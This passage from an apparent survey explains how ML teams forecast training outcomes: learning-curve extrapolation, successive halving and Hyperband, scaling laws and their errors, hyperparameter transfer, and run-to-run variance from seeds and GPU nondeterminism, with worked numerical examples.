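A useful forecast therefore needs a range. *Speeding up Automatic Hyperparameter Optimization of Deep Neural Networks* (Domhan, Springenberg and Hutter, 2015) combines eleven formulas, because no single one fits every learning curve. Its method draws many sets of weights and parameters for the formulas that agree with the points observed so far. Each set predicts a final accuracy, and the spread of these predictions shows how uncertain the forecast is.

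The program stops a run if its chance of beating the best result so far is below 5%. Suppose the best network so far is 90% accurate and the forecast for the current one is 88%. If the forecast has a standard deviation of 1 point, the chance of beating 90% is about 2%, so the program stops the run. If the standard deviation is 2 points, the chance is 16%, so the run continues. On three image recognition datasets, this rule made automatic tuning about twice as fast.

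The tuning program used past results to choose the next setting, so it still needed a result for every setting it tried. Domhan and colleagues stopped only the runs that already looked poor, and for those runs they gave the program the predicted error as a substitute for the real one.

In 2017, Klein and colleagues used a neural network that predicts a full distribution over possible continuations of a training curve, according to *Predicting Deep Neural Network Training Outcomes from Early Training Telemetry* (2026). LC-PFN (2023) is a network trained in advance on artificial curves, so it can extrapolate a new curve almost instantly. In 2024, the tuning method ifBO added a version called FT-PFN, which also takes the run's settings as input. ifBO uses FT-PFN's forecasts to decide which paused runs to resume. *ICICLE* (Fredsgaard, Andersen and Schmidt, 2026) matched FT-PFN's tuning results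 on three benchmarks with a network less than a tenth the size. A method in *Empirical Gaussian Processes* (2026), which learns from real curves from earlier runs, predicted better than LC-PFN and simple power laws, especially when it had seen only a small part of the curve.

### Successive halving and Hyperband

Successive halving stops poor runs without fitting any curve:

1. Train every candidate setting for a short time.
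2. Rank the runs by their current scores and keep the best half, or the best third.
3. Train the survivors until each has had two or three times as much training in total.
4. Repeat until one run is left.

The method assumes that a run ranked near the bottom partway through won't finish at the top. An example in *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) starts with 81 settings and keeps the best third each round. If a full run takes 81 units of training, the rounds use the following amounts of training.

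| Runs in this round | Total training each has had | Units added in this round |
|---|---|---|
| 81 | 1 | 81 |
| 27 | 3 | 54 |
| 9 | 9 | 54 |
| 3 | 27 | 54 |
| 1 | 81 | 54 |

The total is 297 units if the surviving settings resume training where they stopped. Training all 81 settings to the end would take 6,561 units, about 22 times as much.

As with other kinds of screening, the wait can't be shorter than one full run, because the winner still trains for 1 + 2 + 6 + 18 + 54 = 81 units. A team with nine machines would wait 93 units instead of 729, but a team with 81 machines would save no time.

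To shorten the wait further, the team has to act on a forecast of the result. With 81 machines, three runs are left after 27 units. If the team trusts a forecast of which will win, it can start the next experiment then, a third of the way through. The predicted winner can finish in the background as a check. However, this doesn't work if the next experiment needs the finished model, for example to train it further on new data.

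How early a run can safely be dropped depends on how close the runs' final losses are. *Hyperband* (Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2016) uses a band around each run's final loss that contains all its later losses and narrows as training goes on. Two runs are certain to be in the right order once each is within half the final gap of its own final loss. If they will finish at 2.20 and 2.24, each has to be within 0.02 of its final loss, which may not happen until near the end of training. If they will finish at 2.20 and 2.60, each only has to be within 0.20. Dropping the better of two runs raises the final loss least when the two are nearly equal, so the mistakes that are hardest to avoid also do the least harm.

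Nobody knows these bands in advance, so a team with a fixed budget has to guess whether to try many settings briefly or a few for longer. Hyperband tries several compromises by running successive halving repeatedly, each time starting with a different number of settings. With a full run of 81 units and a factor of 3, it does this five times.

| Settings at the start | Training before the first cut |
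|---|---|
| 81 | 1 |
| 34 | 3 |
| 15 | 9 |
| 8 | 27 |
| 5 | 81 (no early cut) |

In the last row, Hyperband trains five settings to the end, so it won't drop a slow starter among them early. For the same reason, Hyperband can't do much worse than picking settings at random and training them fully. *DEHB* (2021), a paper on a successor method, states that Hyperband is at most a constant factor slower. This caution uses much of Hyperband's budget and may turn out to be unnecessary. Li and colleagues still found Hyperband 5 to 30 times faster than popular tuning methods of the time on a range of problems.

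### How much the first fifth of a run reveals

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest recent test, reported in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*. They collected 682 real training runs, showed forecasters the first 20% of each run's curve, and asked them to predict the rest. They also gave language models the settings, a description of the experiment and parts of its code.

The simplest forecast repeats the last observed value, and the test scores every other forecast against it. A skill of 0 means that the forecaster's typical error is as large as the simplest forecast's, 0.7 means that it is 30% as large, and 1 means that there is no error.

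| Type of run | Best language model | Best curve-fitting method |
|---|---|---|
| Initial training on general text (loss) | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Fine-tuning (loss) | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Reinforcement learning, or trial and error (mostly reward) | 0.43 | 0.13 |
| Runs shared by the public (mixed) | 0.31 | 0.07 |

On smooth loss curves, a method given no description of the experiment does nearly as well as the best language models. Rewards fluctuate much more, and for them the description raised Claude Opus 5's skill from 0.33 to 0.43.

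Predictions were worse on public runs partly because those runs were poorly recorded. The public logs had about 7 measurements in each fiftieth of a run, compared with 59 in the others. Zhao and colleagues thinned out the better logs and added noise similar to that in the public ones. This reproduced almost the whole gap between the two groups in how well a curve could fit, even one chosen with hindsight. A team that measures its own runs frequently should therefore get better results than those in the table's last row.

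The strongest models kept most of their skill when they saw 10% of a run instead of 20%. On a subset of the runs, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had a skill of 0.51 to 0.54 after seeing 10%, and 0.61 to 0.62 after 20%. LC-PFN had a skill of 0.18 after 10% and 0.48 after 20%. After 5%, its predictions were worse than repeating the loss measured at 20%.

Data from past runs improved predictions more than extra work on the new run did. When GPT-5.6 Sol was also given the complete curves of three related runs, its error on loss curves fell by 39%. FT-PFN, which is not a language model, predicted about as well with the same three curves, so most of the benefit seems to come from the past curves rather than the language model. Letting the models work as agents, with tools to fit curves and search the code, added little.

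If a run's loss still has 0.25 to fall, a forecast with a skill of 0.7 will typically be off by about 0.08, enough to reverse the order of two settings that will finish 0.05 apart. But an error shared by every run in a comparison lowers skill without changing the runs' order, as Zhao and colleagues confirmed in a simulation. Forecasts can therefore be better than their skill suggests for choosing which runs to continue, though not for predicting the final loss itself.

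They also tested that choice on 85 initial training runs in ten groups, with each group comparing different settings. After 20% of training, GPT-5.6 Sol picked one run per group to continue. On average, the gap between its pick's final loss and the best in the group was at most 1% of the group's full range of final losses. This took about a third of the compute needed to train every run. A team that simply continued the runs leading at that point had to keep a quarter of them in one set of groups and half in the other to do as well. The forecasts gave no such advantage for fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, and ten groups is a small sample.

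### Late drops when the learning rate falls

Most training schedules lower the learning rate towards the end, which makes the loss drop. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) explains this drop with the image of a river valley. A high learning rate moves the model quickly along the valley but makes it bounce between the steep sides. Lowering the rate lets it settle towards the bottom.

A forecaster that ignores the learning-rate schedule can miss the drop in loss that comes when the rate falls. During the training of the small language model *Daedalus-150M* (2026), the loss barely changed between about step 20,000 and step 68,461, while the learning rate stayed at its peak. Nearly all the remaining improvement came after the rate began to fall. An observer had mistaken the plateau for a stall, and a rule that stopped stalled runs would have ended the run before that improvement.

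The late drop can change the candidates' order if some gain more from it than others. For example, one optimizer may lead while the learning rate is high because it tolerates high rates well, but another may gain more when the rate falls. The midpoint of a 100,000-step run also isn't a reliable guide to a 50,000-step run, because the shorter run would already have lowered its learning rate by then.

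Newer formulas include the schedule. The best known comes from Luo, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules*. It replaces training time with the sum of the learning rates used so far, since a step at twice the rate moves the model roughly twice as far. It then subtracts a term for the drop:

*L*(*t*) = *L*₀ + *A* × (*S*(*t*) + *S*_w)^(−*α*) − *D*(*t*).

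Here *S*(*t*) is the sum of the learning rates since the warm-up, the opening phase in which the rate climbs to its peak, and *S*_w is the sum during the warm-up. *D*(*t*) adds up the effects of all the cuts in the learning rate. If η_*k* is the rate at step *k*, and *S*_*k*(*t*) is the sum of the rates from step *k* to step *t*, then

*D*(*t*) = *B* × Σ (η_(*k*−1) − η_*k*) × [1 − (*C* × η_*k*^(−*γ*) × *S*_*k*(*t*) + 1)^(−*β*)].

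The first bracket is the size of a cut, so a bigger cut lowers the loss more. The second starts near 0 and rises towards 1, so the effect is gradual.

The researchers fitted the formula's seven constants to three runs of up to 24,000 steps, then predicted the loss in runs with other schedules, some lasting 72,000 steps. For models with 25 to 400 million parameters, the average error was 0.004 to 0.005. They also used the formula to find the schedule with the lowest predicted loss, which beat the standard schedule in real training. *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025), by a separate group, gives a simpler rule of this kind, with one constant that worked across schedules and model sizes. These forecasts are very accurate, but they cover a narrow kind of change. The formula needs finished runs of the same model before it can predict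 the effect of another schedule, and it has no term for a new architecture or new data.

### Why learning curves cross

Curves can cross even when the schedule is the same. In *Scaling with Collapse*, Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trace many crossings to a quantity they call the timescale, τ. The widely used optimizer AdamW in effect averages its recent updates, and τ is the length of that average as a share of the whole run. A shorter average makes the model improve faster at first but leaves it noisier at the end.

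In their simplified model with a constant learning rate, the avoidable part of the loss after a share *t* of the run is

(*k*/τ) × (1 − e^(−2*t*/τ)) + *M* × e^(−2*t*/τ),

where *k* depends on the noise and *M* is the starting value. With *k* = 0.02 and *M* = 1, two runs would look like this.

| Share of run completed | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.31 | 0.63 |
| 30% | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 0.13 |
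| 100% | 0.20 | 0.06 |

A team that kept the leader at 30% would stop the run that was going to win.

Some crossings can be avoided by keeping the timescale τ constant. This timescale depends on the batch size (how much data the model reads per step), the learning rate and the weight decay (a setting that keeps parameters small), so varying only the batch size also changes τ. Bergsma and colleagues found that the curves crossed when only the batch size varied. When they adjusted the weight decay to keep τ constant, the curves stayed in order, which let them pick the best batch size after about 25% of training.

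When τ has to vary, they correct for the shape of the loss curve. They train a small model with the same τ, schedule and amount of data per parameter, and divide its losses by its final loss. These scaled curves have nearly the same shape at every model size. Suppose setting X has a loss of 2.50 after 30% of training, and its small version was at 1.25 times its final loss at the same point. The forecast for X's final loss is 2.50/1.25 = 2.00. Setting Y has a loss of 2.45, but its small version was at 1.20 times its final loss, so its forecast is 2.04. X is therefore expected to finish with a lower loss than Y, even though its loss is higher at 30%.

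In two searches for the best weight decay, the method found a nearly optimal setting after 30% of training for a model with 1.7 billion parameters and after 10% for one with 3.3 billion. Picking the setting that was ahead at the time worked at first for the larger model but failed for the smaller one.

### Slow starters and irregular curves

Some training choices sacrifice early progress for later gains. A longer warm-up delays learning, and *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains* (2026) studies how long it should be for runs of different lengths. Successive halving with an early first cut would tend to favour short warm-ups. The paper instead fits a formula to partial runs with different warm-ups and extrapolates to longer training. Three runs were usually enough for a useful extrapolation.

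Even a cautious stopping rule will lose some good runs. If a search stops 60 runs that each had a 3% chance of beating the best, it will lose about two improvements on average. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026), a study of training models on people's preferences between answers, found that early rankings of settings could become informative and then fluctuate again. It therefore uses early scores to decide which settings get more training, without fixing one point at which to stop the rest. The study also found that the setting with the lowest validation loss was far from the best on a combined measure of benchmark scores, so even a perfect forecast of loss would have picked the wrong setting.

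Other curves get worse or jump. In *LCDB 1.1*, Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025) examined curves of error against the amount of training data for methods that classify rows of tables. About 14% significantly broke the usual pattern of steady improvement with diminishing returns. Some got worse and never recovered, some got worse for a while, and some improved suddenly. Grokking, a sudden improvement long after progress seems to have stopped, is an extreme case of the last kind. Such departures occurred in under 2% of the curves for decision trees and 28% of those for simple neural networks, though putting the inputs on a common scale fixed most of the neural networks' problems.

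Yan and colleagues then ran successive halving on two groups of five methods, using more data in each round. It almost always found the best or second-best method in the group whose curves rarely crossed, but did so less often in the group whose curves often crossed. Their curves are plotted against data size for small tables, not against training time for language models, so the 14% is weak evidence of how often a large training run will have an ill-behaved curve.

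### What the early curve cannot contain

The first part of a run can't show the effect of a change made later. Zhao and colleagues trained 36 pairs of small language models, and in one model of each pair they froze part of the network partway through training. Forecasters saw only the first 20% of each run, before the freeze, so picking the model that was ahead at that point was right only 46% of the time. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were given a description of the change and got all 36 pairs right. GPT-5.6 Sol predicted that freezing would raise the final loss by 0.098, close to the actual 0.116. But the pairs all repeated the same comparison with different learning rates, schedules and seeds, so a forecaster could get every pair right just by knowing that this kind of freezing does harm.

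Failures are harder to foresee. In a test on 100 runs that failed and 200 similar ones that didn't, the best language models rated the failing run as riskier than a healthy one about 73% of the time when the failure was 2% of the training budget away. This fell to between 61% and 67% when the failure was 10% away. The best general monitor caught only 41% of the failures when allowed one false alarm for every five healthy runs. A threshold on one training measure did better, but that measure was also used to label many of the failures.

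A smaller model's loss curve can help show when a larger run starts to go wrong. When Bergsma and colleagues trained a model with 1.8 billion parameters, its loss visibly rose only after 90% of the run. Comparing the run with a smaller model's curve showed that the loss had begun to drift at about 60%, when the job restarted on different hardware allocations. That timing led them to a numerical bug, which they fixed before repeating the affected part.

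The progress of research agents is even harder to extrapolate. An agent's best score so far stays flat for long stretches, then jumps when the agent finds an improvement. Zhao and colleagues found that no forecaster predicted the rest of a single agent's run better than a baseline that assumed no further progress. Given the first 20% of several runs on the same task, the models could predict which tasks had the most room for improvement, with a rank correlation of about 0.7 between predicted and actual gains. This is useful for deciding where to send more agents, but not for skipping the rest of any one run.

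## When can a small experiment stand in for a large one?

Suppose a team wants to know how good a language model will be after three weeks of training on thousands of chips. It can train several much smaller models by the same method, each in a few hours, then fit a formula to their results and extrapolate to the large model. Researchers call this formula a scaling law. The team can train the small models at the same time, so it has its forecast within hours, before the large run begins.

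A model a tenth the size typically takes about a hundredth of the compute to train, because training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the amount of data, and developers usually increase both together. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, calculate that one run with a billion parameters takes as much compute as 64 runs with 134 million or 65,536 runs with 4 million.

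### The formula and its errors

The best-known formula comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*D*^*β*.

*L* is the final loss, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third from its limited training. Researchers choose *E*, *A*, *B*, *α* and *β* to fit the finished runs. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) refitted the formula to 240 of Hoffmann's runs and got about 1.82 for *E*, 0.35 for *α* and 0.37 for *β*.

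If a team always splits its compute *C* optimally between size and data, the formula simplifies to *E* + *k* × *C*^(−*b*), where *k* is a constant and *b* = *αβ*/(*α* + *β*). With the refitted values, *b* is about 0.178.

Suppose a small run ends with a loss of 3.0, of which 1.8 is unavoidable and 1.2 is avoidable. The planned run uses 1,000 times as much compute. Since 1,000^0.178 is 3.42, the avoidable loss should shrink to 1.2/3.42 = 0.35, so the predicted loss is 1.8 + 0.35 = 2.15. The table compares this forecast with one that uses a slightly smaller exponent and one that uses a plain power law with the same initial slope and no unavoidable loss.

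| Compute multiplied by | Exponent 0.178 | Exponent 0.158 | No unavoidable loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 10 | 2.60 | 2.63 | 2.55 |
| 100 | 2.33 | 2.38 | 2.16 |
| 1,000 | 2.15 | 2.20 | 1.84 |

If the true exponent is 0.158, the avoidable loss is 5% higher than forecast after a tenfold increase in compute and 15% higher after a thousandfold increase. The error in the final loss is only 0.05, but it means that the team, using 1,000 times the compute, would get the performance it had expected from 460 times. Leaving out the unavoidable loss causes a larger error. Forecasts with and without it differ by only 0.05 after the first tenfold increase, which noise could hide, but by 0.31 after the thousandfold increase.

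Even rounding can cause a noticeable error. Hoffmann and colleagues' paper gives *β* as 0.28, although their fitted value was 0.2849. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that, for a run on 100 billion tokens, using the rounded value raises the data term by about 13% and the predicted loss by about 0.04.

### How the first extrapolation misled developers

Kaplan and colleagues made this kind of forecasting popular with *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). The paper's formulas implied that most of a larger compute budget should go toward bigger models, so a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times as large but use only 1.8 times as much data. Developers then built models with 175 to 530 billion parameters and trained most of them on about 300 billion tokens.

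Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models and found that model size and training data should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each for ten times the compute. For 1,000 times the compute, Kaplan's rule gives a model about 155 times as large, while Hoffmann's gives one 32 times as large. To test their rule, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took the same compute as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, compared with Gopher's 60.0%.

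*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) reproduced Kaplan's rule and then corrected Kaplan's methods one at a time. The best model size grows as a power of compute, and the table gives the exponent for one of the paper's two datasets. Hoffmann's rule corresponds to an exponent of 0.5.

| Corrections made so far | Exponent |
|---|---|
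| None | 0.84 |
| Count the last layer's compute | 0.71 |
| Also shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.60 |
| Also tune the optimizer for each model size | 0.50 |

All three problems affected small models most. Leaving out the last layer made the compute estimate too low by roughly 10% for the larger models and 90% for the smallest. The fixed warm-up was so long that some small models reached their best stopping point before it ended. With a fixed batch size, small models trained for only a few hundred steps. An error that shrinks as models grow makes the curve too steep, and extrapolation magnifies the mistake, whereas an error that raises the loss by the same proportion at every size doesn't change the exponent of a plain power law.

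Hoffmann and colleagues had instead blamed the learning-rate schedule, which Kaplan's team did not match to the length of each run. Porian and colleagues found that fixing this moved the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57, so a team can correct a forecast without knowing why the old one was wrong.

### Predicting GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a forecast over a much larger range. OpenAI trained small models by the same method as GPT-4, using at most 1/10,000 of its compute, and fitted a power law with a term for unavoidable loss. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, and without using any results from that run, the company used the power law to predict GPT-4's final loss on internal code that was not in the training data, and the prediction was very accurate.

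This evidence is impressive, but it comes from the developer and concerns one model. The forecast was also for a method OpenAI had already chosen. OpenAI could use the forecast to check whether training was on course, but not whether another method would have done better, which usually requires detecting much smaller differences in loss. OpenAI still had to finish the run because it needed the model itself.

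### Carrying settings from small models to large ones

Large runs are too expensive to repeat with many learning rates, so developers need to choose one using smaller models. The best value for a small model usually doesn't work if it is copied directly to a large one. Each unit in a network adds up weighted inputs from the layer before, and a wider layer gives it more of them. If a training step changes each weight by the same amount as in a narrow model, the combined effect grows with the width. A learning rate that suits a narrow model can therefore be much too high for a wide one.

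Maximal update parametrization, or µP, corrects for this by making the learning rate of the hidden layers inversely proportional to their width and adjusting the size of the random starting weights, as *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) explains. If the best rate for layers 256 units wide is 0.008, µP gives 0.0005 for layers 4,096 units wide, because they are 16 times as wide. The team can then tune the small model instead of the large one.

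The method works well in practice, but according to *On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training* (2026), it deals with larger models and not directly with larger amounts of data. A common alternative is to find the best learning rate at several small scales and fit a power law to those values. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites research showing that µP's benefit comes mainly early in training unless developers also adjust the weight decay. The theory predicts that the best settings will stabilize as width grows, but not how quickly, as *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (2025) notes.

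Mistakes in these settings may matter less for large models. Lourie and colleagues (2026) tried random settings and found that 7.9% came close to the best result for models with 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% for models with 134 million.

### Comparing methods with small models

The same study suggests why many researchers had found scaling laws unreliable below about 100 million parameters. Small models are so sensitive to their settings that a brief search misses the best settings by different amounts at different sizes. Lourie and colleagues fitted laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on models with up to 268 million. When they tried 4 settings per size, no law was visible. With 64, the law was clear but extrapolated poorly, and with 256 it was accurate. A model with 4 million parameters trains in under an hour on one GPU, so a team with enough GPUs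 could try all 256 settings at that size in parallel in about an hour.

Lourie and colleagues then tried the approach on an old dispute about whether to put normalization layers, which keep a network's internal numbers in a stable range, before or after the main operations in each block. Researchers had taken nearly three years to settle on putting them before. Lourie and colleagues reached the same answer with about 1,500 small runs, which by their figures used as much compute as four or five runs of a billion-parameter model.

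However, the researchers knew the accepted answer in advance, and their extrapolation alone did not settle the question. Putting the layers before was better at the sizes they tested. The fitted curves eventually crossed, so that the other design had the lower predicted loss, if each design was allowed its own unavoidable loss, but not if both were assumed to have the same one. Estimates of the unavoidable loss varied widely even between repeated fits of 128 runs each, so the researchers advise against choosing whichever design has the lowest extrapolated loss. They put more weight on results near the sizes tested and on how hard each design is to tune.

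### Choosing training data with small models

*DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) is the largest open test of choices based on small experiments. It trained models on 25 collections of text at 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three seeds for each. The study tested whether the small models could be used to predict which of two collections would give the better model at 1 billion parameters, judged by the average score on ten multiple-choice benchmarks.

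Models with 150 million parameters ranked about 80% of the pairs of collections correctly, and each run needed roughly 2% of the compute of a run at the largest size. If the scores follow a bell curve, 80% pairwise accuracy corresponds to a correlation of 0.81. By the √R² rule, choosing the top-ranked collection would yield about 81% of the best available gain. That is excellent for screening, but a team that replaced the large runs entirely would get about one comparison in five wrong. The largest models in the test were also small by current standards.

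Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight ways of fitting scaling laws to several sizes, and none gave better decisions for the same compute than ranking the collections at one size. Unlike a ranking at one size, a scaling law can in principle predict that one collection will overtake another. But fitting the law also introduces errors, which apparently cancelled out that advantage in this test.

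### Why test scores are harder to predict than loss

Loss usually falls smoothly as models grow, but scores on particular tasks often don't rise smoothly. Suppose a problem requires ten steps, and a model gets each step right with the same probability. If that probability rises from 50% to 70%, the chance of solving the whole problem rises only from 0.1% to 3%. A further rise to 90% brings the chance to 35%. A team that tested only the weaker models would see almost no progress to extrapolate from.

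*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 of them (39%). On the others, scores fell with scale, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, fluctuated a lot or showed no trend. The text used to measure loss also mattered. On one question-answering task, measuring loss on computer code instead of ordinary web text reversed which of two training collections seemed better for a given loss.

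A finer measure helps with some tasks. Magnusson and colleagues recorded the probability that small models gave to the right answer, even when the models would have answered wrongly. This raised pairwise accuracy from about chance to 80% for two sets of programming problems, but didn't help with two sets of mathematics problems.

Forecasters can also learn the shapes of such curves from past models. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trained a network on the histories of publicly available models. The network's predictions of accuracy on 66 tasks were off by 2.0 percentage points on average, compared with 3.6 for a standard S-shaped formula. Even an error of two points can be larger than the difference between two good training methods.

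Teams that change only the model can often avoid the problem by comparing losses. When the training data stay the same, models with equal loss tend to have equal abilities, so the design with the lower loss should also score better. This does not hold when the data change, so Lourie and colleagues limit their 2026 recommendations to changes in the model.

### Which changes keep their order as models grow?

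Suppose method X leaves an avoidable loss of 1.20 in a small run, method Y leaves 1.26, and both have the same unavoidable loss. If both improve with the same exponent, Y's avoidable loss stays 5% higher at every scale. But if X has an exponent of 0.17 and Y has 0.19, Y overtakes X at about 11 times the original compute, because 11^0.02 is about 1.05. At 1,000 times the original compute, Y's loss is 0.03 lower, but a team that compared the methods only in small runs would choose X.

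Changes that fix a problem specific to small models tend to help less as models grow. Porian and colleagues found that a shorter warm-up and better-tuned learning rates and batch sizes greatly reduced the loss of small models but barely helped larger ones. Lowering the learning rate towards the end of training continued to help as the models grew.

The ranking of two settings can also reverse with a small change in model size. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) studied how many times to repeat a limited set of training text. At 35 million parameters, 36 repetitions gave a lower loss than 24. At 80 million, 24 repetitions gave the lower loss by 0.139, a large difference. A likely reason is that larger models memorise repeated text sooner. More runs at 35 million parameters would have measured the difference at that size more precisely,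 but would not have shown that the ranking reverses by 80 million.

A small experiment may predict the broad result of a large one but not the details. *Evidence-Type Competition* (2026) compared ways of teaching models the direction of cause and effect in a set of artificial worlds. At both 25 million and a billion parameters, models learned the reverse direction more often from one kind of training data than from another. But the worlds in which this happened differed between the two sizes. The rank correlation between the two sizes' results on individual worlds was 0.08, compared with 0.87 between seeds at the smaller size. So even when repeated small runs agree, a larger model may behave differently.

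### Ideas that work only at scale

Some methods need an ability that small models lack. Suppose a team wants to train a model by rewarding correct solutions to hard problems, with 16 attempts at each. A large model that succeeds in 10% of its attempts will solve a problem at least once 81% of the time, so it has successes to learn from. A small model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts will almost never earn a reward. The method and all its variants will appear useless in the small experiment, so the team can't rank the variants or extrapolate from the results.

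OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4 had this limit too. Besides the model's loss, OpenAI predicted how often it would solve certain programming problems, using models trained with at most 1/1,000 of its compute. The predictions were mostly accurate, but the method applied only to problems that every small model could solve at least occasionally. On another task, Hindsight Neglect, OpenAI's earlier models had done worse as they got larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

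*Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) points out that researchers have to use larger runs to check which small-model results carry over to large models. Those runs have to include some ideas that did badly at small scale, because otherwise researchers will miss the ones that work only in large models.

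## How much of a training result is chance?

If a team trains the same model twice with the same code and data, the two scores usually differ slightly. Nobody can predict that difference, so it limits how accurately anyone can forecast a single run. It also limits how much a team learns from running the experiment.

### Where the differences come from

Part of the difference between runs comes from the seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. Two runs with the same seed can still differ because of how GPUs add numbers.

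A computer keeps a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers affects the rounding. Suppose it keeps three. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) explains that a GPU splits a long sum among many threads, and some operations add the partial sums in whatever order the threads finish. The software may also choose between several algorithms for the same operation, which *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) lists as another cause of variation. Developers can enforce a fixed order, as DeepSeek did throughout the training system for its V4 model, but this can slow the computation.

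The test also adds chance, because it is a finite sample of questions. A model that happens to get a few more borderline questions right will score higher even if it is no better in general.

### How a rounding error grows

Each training step starts from the parameters that the previous step produced, so a small difference can grow. A difference that grew by 1% per step would be ten million times as large after about 1,620 steps. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, changed a single bit in a network's starting parameters, and the final models disagreed as much as models trained with different seeds. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, confirmed this but found that the effect depends on how long training lasts.

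Using the same seed for both versions of an experiment therefore probably does little to reduce the role of chance, because any real change to the method alters far more than one bit. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, found that this sensitivity is greatest at the start of training and fades quickly. A team testing a change that applies only late in training could start both versions from the same partly trained model, which should make the comparison less noisy.

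Training runs that diverge can still end up equally good, because chance affects which questions a model gets right much more than how many. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) studied 50 training runs of language models, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. Accuracy on multiple-choice tests was generally consistent across seeds, but agreement on individual answers was only moderate, with a Cohen's κ of about 0.5 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). If two models would agree on 25% of four-option questions by chance, a κ of 0.5 means that they agree on about 62%.

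### Is the model lucky, or the test?

Jordan trained a small image classifier 60,000 times, changing only the random seed. Its average accuracy on 10,000 test images was 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.15 points, and the best run beat the worst by 1.4 points. He then split the test images in half. The quarter of runs that did best on one half were only 0.02 points above average on the other, so their models were hardly better than average.

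Suppose a network always gets the same 9,000 of the 10,000 images right and has an even chance on each of the other 1,000. Its accuracy averages 95%. If its errors are independent, the number of correct answers has a standard deviation of √(1,000 × ½ × ½), or about 16 images, which is 0.16 points. Jordan calculated this standard deviation from the real error rate on each image and got 0.145 points, close to the 0.149 he had measured. He estimated that accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar images would vary by only 0.033 points between seeds.

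The models' true accuracy varied by 0.52 points after 4 passes over the data, about sixteen times as much as after 64. Teams often use short runs for screening, so chance may affect their screening results more than it would affect full runs.

Fine-tuning can also produce models that really differ in quality. When Jordan fine-tuned the language model BERT-Large 1,000 times on a small task, the true accuracy of the resulting models varied by about 2 points. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that scores varied between fine-tuning runs by roughly twice the sampling error of its 1,000-question test. Independent errors on borderline questions cannot produce that much variation, so some of those models were probably better than others.

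Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, compared the sources of variation on five tasks, including image recognition and sentence classification. They varied one source at a time over 200 runs. The choice of examples for the training and test sets mattered most. Starting weights generally caused less than half as much variance. Data order and repeating the search for good settings each caused about as much as starting weights. The total variation was about as large as a typical published improvement.

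### Measurements on language models

The loss of a language model varies little between seeds. *Three-Phase Transformer* (2026) trained a model with 5.5 million parameters from five sets of starting weights and got an average loss of 2.628, with a standard deviation of 0.003. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) measured a standard deviation of 0.0036 for other small models. A difference of 0.05 between two settings is more than ten times either figure, so one run of each is enough to choose between them.

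Benchmark scores vary more. In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026), the average score on a set of benchmarks had a standard deviation across three seeds of 0.4 to 0.6 points at 1.34 billion parameters and less than 0.1 at 3.33 billion. With so few seeds, these estimates are rough. Training the larger model on a new random selection of documents changed its score by 0.45 points, much more than a new seed did. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) also used three seeds to train models with 3 billion parameters. The large gains from synthetic pre-pretraining appeared with every seed, but its effect on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points.

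A standard deviation can understate the risk of a very bad run. Two of van der Wal and colleagues' 50 runs, both at the largest model size, had sudden spikes in the loss and fell well outside the normal range. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) notes that repeating runs with new seeds is uncommon for larger models, so many comparisons at that scale would miss such a problem. The paper cites two comparisons at 1 to 8 billion parameters that ran each method once. One of the paper's own methods failed to converge with one of three seeds.

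### Reinforcement learning

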